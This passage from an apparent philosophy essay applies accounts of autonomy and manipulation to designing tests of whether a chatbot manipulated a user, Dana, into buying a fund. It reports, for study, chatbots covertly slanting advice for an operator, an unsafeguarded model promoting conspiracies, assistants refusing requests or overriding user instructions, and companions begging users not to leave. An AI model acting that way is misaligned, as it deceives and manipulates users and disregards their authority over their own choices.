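Beth now endorses her work just as Ann does, so a theory based only on their present attitudes has to treat them alike. Frankfurt accepts that result, but many people find it hard to believe. Mele thinks Beth differs from Ann because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One’s Mental Life*, quotes Mele's list of these capacities. People who have them can strengthen or weaken their desires to fit their judgements, bring their emotions into line, and assess and revise their values. They can also resist motives that would lead them to violate their own principles for forming beliefs. Ann used such capacities in becoming who she is, whereas Beth's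 played no part in her change.

The bypassing explanation does not require a manipulator. It applies equally well to a variant De Marco discusses, in which an electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle changes the victim's values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* adds that bypassing views can also explain cases in which the manipulator has gone offline or succeeds by luck. This helps considerably in assessing chatbots, because an examiner can ask whether a conversation bypassed Dana's capacities without deciding whether the chatbot intended anything.

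Matthew Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, denies that such a history excuses anyone. He considers another of Mele's stories, in which brainwashers turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert argues, the victim may reasonably blame her, because blame responds to ill will and hers is real. Talbert may be right about blame, but the question in Dana's case is what someone did to her. The brainwashers clearly wronged Beth, whether or not her own victims may resent her.

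It is harder to extend conclusions about brainwashing to a chat about savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation calls the reprogramming in stories like Beth's "global manipulation" and notes that few philosophers have explored how it relates to the ordinary kind. Strictly understood, bypassing would not cover any of the tactics Irving might use on Tonya, such as nagging her or making her feel guilty, because she can still deliberate. A chatbot likewise influences Dana through text that she reads and thinks about.

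Mele's formal condition is narrower still. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, holds that people are not responsible for an action if (1) for years their values ruled out even a desire to do it; (2) they were responsible for having those values; (3) recent manipulation, to which they did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed those values so that the action became attractive; and (4) the new values leave them unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of other implanted values. Dana's case meets almost none of these conditions, since she had never ruled out investing and nobody changed her values overnight. Mele designed the condition for extreme cases, so Dana's failure to meet it doesn't show that the chatbot's influence was acceptable. For ordinary influence, it is more useful to ask how much chance Dana had to use her capacities.

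The change that matters may also be the loss of a value. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, describes Matt, who worked for years to become a good father but kept some selfish values. Scientists erase his parental values while he sleeps and add nothing. In the morning he takes out a loan for a new car and does not pay for his daughter's education. He acts only on values he already had, but De Marco argues that the scientists changed their strength relative to the values that used to compete with them. A chatbot might wear down Dana's caution about risky investments over months, and an examiner who looked only for new beliefs would miss this change.

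### Upbringing and agents without a past

Parents begin shaping their children's values long before the children can assess them. If bypassing makes an attitude alien, it is hard to see how anyone's values could be their own. Cyr develops this worry into an argument that a bad history cannot by itself rule out responsibility. Cyr's example is a child performing the first action for which anyone could hold them responsible. The child is responsible for that action even though their character is entirely a matter of luck. Cyr argues that Beth does not differ from such a child in any relevant way, so she can be responsible too.

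Mele replies that there is a difference, because even before children are responsible for anything, they learn from the consequences of what they do and adjust their behaviour, which gives them some control over their values. He imagines Mickey, a very nice little boy who has just reached the age of responsibility. One night manipulators replace his values with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming Mickey seems unfair, although he was never responsible for his earlier, nicer values either. Cyr disagrees. He compares two small boys with the same capacities and values, one of whom acquired them in the usual way and the other by recent manipulation, and thinks both are responsible for what they do.

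Mickey's case seems to favour Mele, although intuitions about imaginary children are not very strong evidence. Cyr proposes a compromise, in which manipulation reduces responsibility without removing it. He supports this with another of Mele's examples. Carl has resolved to stop eating snacks and usually resists his urges, but gives in about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him an urge of the usual strength, and he eats the snack. Carl still seems responsible, even though the message bypassed his reasoning. Cyr argues that if responsibility comes in degrees, we don't need to identify a point between Carl's case and Beth's where it suddenly disappears.

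A view that allows for degrees also suits chatbots, whose influence is usually closer to Carl's message than to Beth's brainwashing. Values instilled by manipulation may also become a person's own over time. In a later version of Beth's story, she comes to embrace her implanted values after a year of hard philosophical work, because they support what she always valued most. Mele allows that she can then be responsible for acting on them. So Dana's attachment to the chatbot could become more her own the longer it lasted, which would benefit the company.

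Upbringing is less of a problem for Christman's account, because most people who learn how their parents taught them to be thrifty do not reject thrift. But his distorting factors include an education that severely limits opportunities to raise questions. Many strict upbringings might fit that description, including some whose results people are glad of.

Imaginary agents with no past raise the opposite difficulty. Mele describes Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to give up any of them. If Athena is possible, she seems capable of responsibility for her first action, so a good history cannot be necessary. Mele doesn't say whether she is possible. His condition requires only that an agent lack a certain kind of bad history, and Athena meets it because she has no history. An examiner can likewise look for an episode that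 bypassed Dana's capacities, without having to certify everything that made her who she is.

### Undistorted reflection

Christman's fifth condition is meant to stop a regress. If manipulators could influence how people reflect on their histories, he would need a further test of that reflection, and so on. His examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent concentration, and torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives. To judge subtler influences, an examiner needs to know what makes a factor distorting. Answering that the factor manipulates would be circular, as it was for Dworkin.

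Christman can avoid the circularity by describing distorting factors as those that guarantee a particular result when a person appraises herself. An examiner could look for such a guarantee without first defining manipulation. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman, whose view De Marco examines, apply this description to the case of Jane, a generous woman in whom a surgeon secretly implants miserly desires. If the surgeon also makes her unable to reject those desires whatever she learns, she lacks the capacity for critical reflection, and her approval of them does not count.

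De Marco's counterexample is Sadie, whose manipulators make her miserly but only weaken her aversion to acquiring desires in this way. She can still reject her miserliness, and she resents the intervention a little, but she would not feel alienated from the result. Nothing guarantees this response, and she can reflect as well as anyone else. She therefore meets Christman's conditions, yet the manipulation still seems to reduce her responsibility. One could reply that her manipulators intended her response, but an account that relied on intention would fail in cases like the Bermuda Triangle one, which involve none. De Marco concludes that a historical view must also consider whether the change bypassed the person's control.

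Christman himself raises the broader problem that everyone's reflection is distorted to some degree. People credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. He answers that citizens have authority to speak for their own values because democratic decisions require mutual respect, even if they do not know themselves especially well. This is a good reason to let Dana decide whether to keep her fund, but it does not make her reaction reliable evidence about how the chatbot influenced her.

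### The disclosure test

Christman's account suggests a test that puts his imagined reflection into practice. An examiner records Dana's opinion before and after the chat. The examiner then shows her the transcript, the operator's instruction and the personal data the chatbot used to tailor its advice, and asks whether she now rejects the view she reached. The examiner also asks, as a separate question, whether she objects to how the chatbot led her there. That answer would also be important under Dworkin's procedural independence, but for Christman the first question matters more. He wants acceptance that holds up under varied conditions, so the examiner should ask again on another day, when any initial anger has passed.

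Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which in some cases argued for the theory. When the model was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, its arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After participants learned that the model had misled them and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

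These results show that people can abandon a belief a chatbot has just given them, but they do not isolate the effect of learning how they came to hold it, because participants received the disclosure and the rebuttal together. If the correction had only removed the chatbot's influence, belief should have returned roughly to its starting point. It fell below that point, which suggests that the correction was itself persuasive.

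### What the lost points mean

Suppose a slanted chat about funds raises people's average agreement with a statement from 50 to 62 on a 0 to 100 scale. After disclosure, agreement falls to 54, reversing 8 of the 12 points. This reversal does not by itself show that two thirds of the influence was manipulative.

But people may have lowered their ratings simply because they distrust a company that instructs its chatbot to recommend its fund, and they might do so even if the chatbot had given them excellent reasons. Christman asks whether people reject a belief because of the process that formed it, not because they distrust its source. To separate these two reactions, researchers need a control group that has an honest chat with a chatbot from the same company, under the same instruction to favour the fund, and then receives the same kind of disclosure. Another group has the slanted chat but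 no disclosure, to show how much opinions fade over the same period. The invented figures below show how the comparison might work.

| Group | Before | After the chat | Second rating | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted chat, then disclosure | 50 | 62 | 54 | 8 pp |
| Honest chat, then disclosure | 50 | 62 | 57 | 5 pp |
| Slanted chat, no disclosure | 50 | 62 | 61 | 1 pp |

Fading accounts for 1 pp of the 8 pp drop. The honest group lost 4 pp more than fading explains, presumably because its members distrusted the company. That leaves 3 pp as a reaction to how the slanted chat worked. If the honest group had also fallen to 54, there would be no sign that people objected to anything except the source.

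The subtraction is rough. It assumes that both chats changed opinions equally, but an honest chat may well persuade less. It also assumes that the causes simply add up, but people who see that a company slanted its advice may distrust it more.

In version B, the disclosure may also contain new facts about the fund. If the examiner tells Dana that the chatbot left out the year the fund lost a third of its value, she learns about the loss and may change her mind for that reason alone. That would be closer to Tarsney's test than to Christman's. The examiner could at first say only that the chatbot omitted some bad results, and reveal the figures later.

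The 4 pp that remain are ambiguous too. They could come from people who considered the disclosure and decided that the arguments were good, or from people who reject the influence but are still affected by it. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that warning users about an assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. The 4 pp could also be an average across a third of people who kept the full 12 pp shift and two-thirds who kept none of it. The examiner therefore has to ask people directly whether they reject the view, as well as recording where they put the slider.

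### The capacity test

Mele's account suggests checking whether Dana could question what the chatbot told her, compare it with alternatives and refuse the recommendation, and whether she did. The transcript shows what she did. Whether she actually reflected matters because, as Christman points out, someone who can reflect but never does is not autonomous with respect to traits she would reject if she thought about them.

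To test the "could" part, an examiner can restart the chatbot with the same instruction and the same conversation up to the recommendation. The examiner then types what Dana might have typed, such as asking about the fund's worst year, asking for a cheaper alternative, or saying she would rather not invest. Replies vary, so the examiner repeats each message perhaps twenty times. If the chatbot directly answers the question about the worst year nineteen of the twenty times, Dana had a real opportunity to find out. If it usually changes the subject, or keeps pressing after she declines, she did not have a fair chance to use her judgement.

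Dana may also have rules of her own, such as never buying a financial product without comparing three. If the chatbot persuades her that there is no time for that, this is a warning sign on Mele's list, because she has formed a belief in a way that violates her own principles. An examiner can use her rule as the standard instead of imposing a different one.

If Dana didn't question the chatbot, that alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Most people take a pharmacist's advice without questioning it, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. So the examiner should give more weight to what the chatbot would have allowed than to how inquisitive Dana was. But someone who is exhausted or grieving may be unable to use the opportunity to ask questions, and rerunning the chatbot would not reveal that.

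### Dana's three conversations

In version A, both tests give the right result. As in the interview, learning about the instruction gives Dana little reason to change her mind, and the chatbot would have answered her questions and accepted a refusal.

The tests give different results for version B. It probably fails the historical test, because Dana would reject the conclusion once she saw that the chatbot picked its facts to match her fear of never affording a home. The same conversation may well pass the capacity test. Dana compared the fund with a savings account, and she could have asked about bad years and received an honest answer. She reasoned properly, but from a misleading selection of facts. The capacity test is better at catching evasion and pressure.

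In version C, Dana resembles Sadie. She can still reject the advice, but the months of companionship may have weakened her objection to this kind of influence, so that she reads the instruction, minds a little, and keeps the fund. The logs might show that she gradually stopped checking the chatbot's suggestions elsewhere, and that she once said she would never risk her house deposit but no longer mentions it. An examiner could not easily tell whether the chatbot weakened her caution or she changed her mind. Checking less is also sensible if the chatbot's advice has turned out well.

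By the five requirements, both tests are fairly observable if the company hands over its records. The disclosure test is better at distinguishing honest from slanted advice, but only with the right control group. Neither test depends on whether the fund is a good investment. But someone has to write the disclosure, and Christman's phrase "adequately described" leaves them a difficult choice of wording. "The chatbot selected facts relevant to your worries" and "the company exploited your fears" could describe the same conversation, and people would probably react to them differently.

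Companies could tamper with both tests. A chatbot can warn Dana that critics will call it biased and tell her to ignore them, which may prepare her to dismiss the disclosure. It can also end every recommendation with "Do you have any questions?", creating a record of opportunities that nobody uses. The tests cost less than Tarsney's measurements. Costello and colleagues used a second AI conversation to correct participants' beliefs, which is much cheaper than an interviewer, though it means using one persuasive system to undo the effects of another. Version C would require someone to read months of logs full of details about Dana's work and family, and she might reasonably refuse.

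Both tests also come after the influence. By the time anyone shows Dana the transcript, her £1,000 is in the fund. A company could run the tests on volunteers before releasing a chatbot, and this would work for single conversations like those in A and B. To test version C in advance, researchers would have to spend months getting volunteers attached to a chatbot and then use that attachment to sell them something.

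## Relational accounts as tests

Versions B and C differ only in Dana's friendship with the chatbot. The historical tests could detect this difference only through changes in her attitudes. Relational accounts tie autonomy to a person's relationships, so an examiner can also study the friendship itself.

Relational accounts of autonomy come mostly from feminist philosophy. According to Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because they associated it with an ideal of the self-sufficient man. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, gives the example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to pursue his art. Many people saw this as autonomous, although his career had depended on his family's support. Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy*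 (2000) is part of a later effort to keep the ideal of autonomy without requiring self-sufficiency. They use "relational autonomy" as an umbrella term for theories that start from the idea that people are shaped by their relationships, class, race and gender. These theories try to explain how oppression can undermine people's autonomy even when nobody is threatening them and they can reason well.

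### Causes and constituents

Baumann's *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008) sets out the main division among relational accounts. In causally relational accounts, relationships affect how people develop and exercise autonomy. In constitutively relational accounts, a person's social environment or standing is part of what autonomy is.

Almost everyone can accept the causal claim, since children learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends. Relationships can also do harm. Paul Benson describes a woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her excitable personality as a mental disorder. She can still reason perfectly well, but she loses confidence in her judgement, and she does not resist because the medical establishment seems to support him. One explanation of what has gone wrong, suggested by Trudy Govier's work on self-trust, is that people cannot govern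 themselves by reflection if they no longer rely on their own conclusions. A chatbot that kept reminding Dana of her past mistakes with money could weaken her self-trust in a similar way without mentioning a fund.

If only the causal claim is true, months of companionship are a reason to suspect damage to Dana's thinking, but an examiner still has to find it. If the constitutive claim is also true, the terms of the friendship could make her less autonomous even if her thinking is undamaged.

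### Oshana's social conditions

Marina Oshana defends a constitutive account, on which autonomous people have power and authority in practice over the choices that matter most to the direction of their lives. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, summarises Oshana's conditions. People must be able to pursue goals that differ from those of anyone who dominates them, have enough options that nobody can force them into caring for others, and have access to a wide range of rights and opportunities.

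Oshana's hardest cases are people who are content without these things. She imagines someone who knowingly and freely chooses to become a slave. From then on a master decides how the slave lives, "whether or not punitive treatment is ever realized". Her Taliban Woman accepts a life in which she may not earn money, has no legal custody of her children and can travel only with a male relative's permission. In Oshana's view she is not autonomous, however sincerely she endorses this life. Oshana also writes that the Deferential Wife, Thomas Hill's example of a woman who always puts her husband's wishes first, lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

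By contrast, a newly released prisoner is autonomous on this account even if he would rather go back to prison, provided he is rationally competent. Khader takes another pair of cases from Oshana that is closer to Dana's. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through exactly the same psychological processes, but only one lives in a society where she could leave. Oshana can say that the woman who could leave is more autonomous.

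These conditions are hard to apply directly to a chatbot. Dana can delete the app, and nobody has taken away her job or her children. Oshana also describes a condition of a person's whole life, and someone who lacks it may still be autonomous about a particular purchase. But the idea that power over someone matters even when nobody uses it does apply. In version A the company has not abused Dana's trust, but it could change the chatbot's instruction tonight without her knowing.

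### Westlund's answerability

For Andrea Westlund, the relational element of autonomy is a disposition within the person to hold herself answerable to outside critics for the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is prepared to listen and respond to people who question it, even if their arguments never persuade her, and the other is not. Westlund counts the first woman as autonomous in this respect, although Oshana's conditions might well exclude both.

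The Deferential Wife lacks this disposition. Lee (2022), in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*, describes Westlund's version of the case, in which a friend asks the wife why she is moving to another city for her husband's job. She searches for an answer and finally says that she just wants him to have what he wants. Westlund contrasts her with an Anti-Feminist who also defers to her husband, but for religious reasons that she is willing to discuss.

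People can be answerable for a commitment without winning an argument about it. Westlund (2011), *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, explains that answerability involves some humility, because people must be open to discovering that they cannot defend a commitment. Overconfidence can therefore undermine autonomy too. James Rocha had given the example of Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a comedy sketch who does not know that he is black and has written many books defending his views. Westlund thinks Bigsby is in the grip of his values, since he cannot consider that they might be mistaken.

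John Christman questioned whether answerability is really relational. In commentaries by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), he pointed out that if the purpose of answering critics is to make sure we have good reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. He saw answerability as a competence, the ability to sort through one's reasons. Westlund replied that a deeply deferential person may have that ability but lacks the sense that they owe anyone an answer, because they hear every challenge as addressed through them to somebody else.

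Stoljar (2018) objects in *Answerability* that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. The objection seems strong in cases like Taliban Woman's, since a person can be ready to explain her life to anyone and still have no power to change it. It is weaker for Dana, who can sell her fund whenever she likes.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie's answer to such disputes is that the rival theories describe different parts of autonomy. Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, proposes a multidimensional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out the three dimensions:

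- Self-determination consists in having the opportunities one needs to make important decisions and carry them out. Oshana's conditions belong here.
- Self-governance consists in having the necessary skills and capacities, which is what theories of critical reflection describe.
- Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as having the authority to decide, and it corresponds to theories of answerability.

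A chatbot could affect each of these separately. It could hide cheaper funds from Dana, or she could lose the habit of comparing products because it always does so for her. She could also come to feel that decisions about money are not really hers to make. A single autonomy score would not show these differences. But Mackenzie's scheme leaves open whether a person needs all three dimensions, or how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

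### The paternalism objection

Khader argues that constitutive accounts are bad for the people they are meant to help. If good social conditions are part of autonomy, oppressed people are less autonomous by definition. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason not to force people to do things for their own good, so these accounts weaken that protection for people whom others already dominate. They also seem to confirm the old prejudice that such people cannot judge their own interests. Christman's related objection is that Oshana's conditions build in an ideal of equality that reasonable people can reject.

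Oshana accepts part of this, writing that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to preserve a person's autonomy. She also replies that social conditions, not a philosopher's concept, diminish people's autonomy. Khader answers that we have some choice about which concepts to adopt and should consider what people will do with them.

Stoljar replies that women need the freedom not to follow oppressive norms, and that one can provide this freedom without making anyone use it. But Khader points out that some opportunities exist only if most people have to comply. Compulsory vaccination, for example, may be the best way to give everyone the opportunity to avoid rubella. Mackenzie suggests that rationality, rather than autonomy, is what entitles people to freedom from coercion. She also argues that separating the dimensions of autonomy prevents anyone from overriding a person's will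 merely to give them more opportunities. Khader thinks this is ad hoc unless Mackenzie can explain why self-governance should outweigh the other dimensions. Humphries (2025) continues the dispute in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, siding with accounts like Oshana's.

Khader exempts Westlund's view from the objection because it does not require good social conditions. Lee (2022) goes further and recommends dialogue as a safeguard against paternalism. Lee argues that before people declare a contented housewife non-autonomous, they should ask for her reasons and be willing to revise their judgement. Lee does not think answerability is enough for autonomy, because someone may articulately defend values that oppression taught them.

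For chatbots, the strength of Khader's objection depends on what happens when one fails the test. If a regulator stopped Dana from using her companion, the objection would apply fully. It applies much less to a rule that the company must reveal its instruction, because that rule wouldn't override Dana's choice. But rules for companies can still hurt users. If a company made the chatbot colder to comply, Dana would lose something she cares about, and Khader's point is that we should count this as a real loss.

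### Vulnerability in long conversations

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to companion chatbots. They argue that the harm usually lies in how a relationship with the chatbot develops. The same sympathetic reply may console one user, entrap another and strengthen a third user's delusion. So they think it is a mistake to remove warm language from every reply. Companions can help isolated people, and a colder system could do the same harm if users had unlimited access to it.

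Xu and colleagues also reject listing vulnerable groups and restricting what those groups may do. If someone is 78, widowed, living alone and managing heart failure, it is unclear which group's rules should apply. People also become vulnerable after a divorce or a lost job without joining any listed group. Xu and colleagues draw on Florencia Luna's idea that vulnerability comes in layers, so a person is vulnerable to something in particular, under certain conditions. They would therefore assess a "vulnerability situation", made up of the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern forming in the relationship, and the technical and commercial setting. Group membership can still raise the level of protection, especially for children, whose risks may not show in what they type.

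Two of their five types of situation fit version C. In an autonomy situation, decisions gradually pass to the system, or the system shapes them without the user noticing. In a relational situation, the user's emotional investment leaves them exposed to how the system responds. Xu and colleagues also use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for cases where an attempt to help makes a person more vulnerable, as when a chatbot meant to relieve loneliness displaces the friends who could have relieved it. This kind of assessment applies only while the situation lasts, so nobody has to label Dana a vulnerable person. This partly answers Khader's worry about disrespect, although someone still has to decide when a friendship has become too exclusive.

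Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied a different risk of long relationships, "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets its picture of a user override the user's current requests. Yang collected 118 public reports of how assistants used shared history or handled users' changes of direction. In one, an assistant refused a user's request for a last image prompt, listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day and called the requests procrastination. The reports are selected anecdotes, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

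Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people. When the instruction was to cancel an arrangement but the assistant wrote a letter suspending it, 75% sent the letter. Eleven of them said their final intention was still to cancel, so the letter clearly didn't match what they wanted. The others may have decided that a suspension would do. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction.

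Suppose Dana tells her AI companion to sell the fund, and it drafts an order to sell half because she has always said she wants to buy a home. She can still reject the order, but her instruction no longer determines what the companion does. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that authority over one's choices depends partly on others recognising it. A companion that treats Dana's instruction as a symptom to manage withholds that recognition.

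### Same message, different relationship

A test whose only input is the message cannot distinguish version B from version C, because the message is the same in both. Making the test more sophisticated will not help. An examiner needs a second input that describes the relationship in which Dana received the message.

There is also reason to think that *r* matters. A friend's recommendation carries extra weight because the friend knows us and wants things to go well for us. In version C, Dana has grounds to believe that the chatbot knows her, but the company gave it the goal of selling the fund, so she is mistaken if she takes its recommendation as a friend's. In version B she has less reason to make this mistake, although she could still assume that the chatbot is impartial. The words are equally misleading about the fund in both versions, but in C they also rely on trust that the relationship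 does not justify.

### The relationship checklist

Oshana's conditions suggest four questions about Dana and the chatbot. An examiner can score each answer from 0 (no problem) to 2 (a serious problem).

Stoljar's more recent work requires that people be able to defy oppressive norms without loss, but nobody can give up a valued friend without loss. When asking whether users can leave, the examiner should therefore count only penalties that the provider has added. Some users in Yang's collection reported companions that begged them not to delete the app. A company might also refuse to let users take their chat history to a competitor. Examiners can check for both by opening test accounts, using them for a while and trying to leave.

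The examiner tests Dana's access to other views by telling the chatbot that she plans to ask her sister about the fund, then recording whether it encourages her, changes the subject or sounds hurt. The examiner also asks Dana whom she has consulted lately. The examiner compares the data the company holds about Dana with what the company has told her about itself, to find out what each knows about the other. The operator's instruction shows whose goals set the terms, and the examiner can check whether Dana can see or change it.

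The invented scores below assume that in version C Dana no longer asks anyone else about money and cannot take her chat history with her.

| Question | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Can she leave without penalty? | 0 | 1 |
| Does she have access to other views? | 0 | 2 |
| Who knows what about whom? | 1 | 2 |
| Whose goals set the terms? | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 7 |

So the checklist separates B from C. But version A would also score 3, because the company has the same hidden instruction and the same hold over Dana, even though its chatbot gives her balanced advice. And if the chatbot gave Dana that balanced advice after months of friendship, she would still score 7, though it would be hard to call the advice manipulative. The score measures how exposed she is to misuse and cannot show that any misuse took place. To establish that, an examiner would also have to test the advice itself,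 for example with the disclosure test.

Adding up the points is also crude. A doctor knows far more about a patient than the patient knows about the doctor, and we accept this because the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. Unequal knowledge is more worrying when the better-informed party has something to sell. It would be better to report the four scores separately and look closely at any relationship that scores 2 on both knowledge and goals.

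Examiners can observe most of the evidence if the company opens its records, and they need to answer the two questions about leaving and goals only once per product. Of the tests so far, the checklist therefore takes the least work to apply to long relationships, though examiners must still ask individual users about their other sources of advice. It is also fairly hard to game, because Dana's fondness for the chatbot does not improve its score. A company could still add an export button that nobody can find, or have the chatbot recommend other advisers in a discouraging tone, so examiners would have to try these features themselves.

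Neutrality is more of a problem because the checklist presupposes what a good relationship looks like, as Christman would object, even though it assumes nothing about which investment is best. Some people happily rely on one trusted adviser for everything. Examiners can reduce the problem by scoring what the provider does to discourage people from seeking other advice, and treating Dana's own habits only as a reason to look further.

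### The unaided-defence test

Westlund's account suggests asking Dana to defend her new view without the assistant. A few days after the purchase, a critic asks her why she chose the fund and then raises two or three objections. One of them should be good and new to her, such as the fund's bad year. The critic awards up to two points for each of the following:

- She gives a reason for the purchase, or a reason for relying on the chatbot's judgement about it.
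- She takes up the objections by answering them, conceding something or saying that she will check.
- She treats the questions as hers to answer and does not simply pass them on to the chatbot.

The critic does not judge Dana by whether she wins the argument or chose the better fund. A person may also defer for good reasons. If Dana says she would have to ask the chatbot, the critic asks why she trusts it about investments. She might answer that it has been right about her budget for months and that she checked its figures. She would then be like the Anti-Feminist, who can defend her deference. If she can say only that the chatbot knows her, she is closer to the Deferential Wife.

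Some people are bad at giving reasons for their choices on any topic. Lee (2022) worries that answerability favours the articulate and discusses Betty, a hospital patient who refused potentially life-saving skin grafts and would not tell her doctors why. Westlund thinks Betty was in the grip of her independence, but she also allows that people can show answerability in other ways, including private reflection, and need not answer every challenge. A challenge is legitimate only if the critic's relationship to the person explains why they are asking. Dana may reasonably feel that she owes an explanation to her sister but not to a stranger. The test should therefore allow written or delayed answers, and a friend could ask the questions.

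The critic can also compare Dana's defence of the fund with her defence of a similar recent decision made without the chatbot, such as buying a laptop. Suppose she scores 1 out of 6 on the fund and 5 on the laptop, while a shy neighbour who bought the same fund scores 2 on both. The neighbour is bad at interviews, but Dana's 4-point gap suggests something is different about the fund. Because investments may be harder to discuss than laptops, researchers would also need a comparison group who had received honest advice about the fund.

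Dana would probably do well in version A. She might also do well in version B, where she can explain that house prices have grown faster than money in savings accounts and would take the news of the bad year seriously. She has been misled but is still answerable for her view. In version C she might repeat the same reasons, but she is more likely to refer the critic to the chatbot or to dismiss the bad year because her friend would have mentioned it. So the test can separate C from B but not B from A, and passing it does not show that the advice was honest.

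The interview is observable, and the critic can conduct it without deciding whether the fund is a good investment. The critic must still judge what counts as taking up an objection, so two raters should score each transcript to see whether they agree. Coaching is a bigger threat to the test, because a chatbot could give Dana a ready answer to every familiar criticism, leaving her as fluent and as closed-minded as Bigsby. Critics can guard against this by searching the logs for objections the chatbot has already rehearsed with her and raising different ones.

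Interviewing 300 users for 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. A developer could do this for each major product but could not interview every user. A language model from another company could serve as Christman's machine and ask the questions, which would reduce the time people spend interviewing. Westlund might object that nobody owes a machine an answer, and some users would probably agree. An AI critic could also talk Dana out of the fund while testing her, so raters should record how she responds to an objection before the critic argues further.

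## Reasons-based accounts as tests

Asking Dana to defend her purchase can show how open-minded she is about it, but not whether the advice was honest. Reasons-based accounts start instead with whether the advice influenced her through reasons. An examiner can therefore apply them without questioning Dana, by studying the conversation and the system that produced it.

### Hidden influence and trickery

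*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying.

This definition works well for the case of a bank that detects when people are desperate for money and shows them advertisements for high-interest loans, because the customers see an ordinary advertisement and don't know why they were shown it at that moment. The definition also distinguishes between encouraging people to eat well with a nutrition label, which openly helps them think, and doing so by putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, which relies on their not noticing. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria's approach plausibly manipulative,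 though perhaps justified.

Open guilt-tripping is a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that manipulators in such cases have tried to hide their strategy and failed, but Janice's father hides nothing. They also argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account, but knowing about it does not always help. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, and still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden,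 its targets could end it by noticing it, which would make victims partly responsible for stopping it.

Robert Noggle understands manipulation as trickery. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) describes Noggle's original account as covering attempts to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. A scammer who poses as a relative in trouble counts as a manipulator because he is trying to cause a false belief. Someone who describes a famine vividly so that a listener gives it proper weight need not count as one, even though the vivid details are not reasons to donate.

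Noggle's account works poorly when nobody intends a mistake. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes website owners who only want more sales and let software pick the winning design, which may trick customers. The account also has trouble with sincere manipulators, because the ideals it uses are the influencer's own. If the company behind Dana's fund honestly thought that fear was the right response to house prices, frightening her would not be manipulation under Noggle's account.

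### Indifference to reasons

Moti Gorin is concerned with influence that does not track reasons, meaning the influencer would use it whether or not good reasons supported the conclusion. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, retells Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win the election. Presumably she would switch to slurs if slurs worked better. Gorin's account can explain what is suspicious about her, but Noggle's would struggle to, because she need not be trying to get voters to make any mistake.

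A barrister is a harder case for Gorin's account. She argues for whichever side hires her, so her conclusions do not track reasons either, but few people would say that she manipulates a jury by presenting honest evidence well. Perhaps this is because the jury, unlike Dana, also hears from a barrister on the other side.

On Klenk's indifference view, whether an influence is manipulative depends on why its method was chosen. In his 2021 definition, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for it. A car dealer who sincerely believes you need the car still manipulates you if he chooses his sales pitch only because it works. Klenk later restated the view in terms of function, so that it no longer requires a manipulator with a mind. On this version, an influence is manipulative if it serves some goal, such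 as keeping people watching videos, and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. This covers the website whose owners intended no trick.

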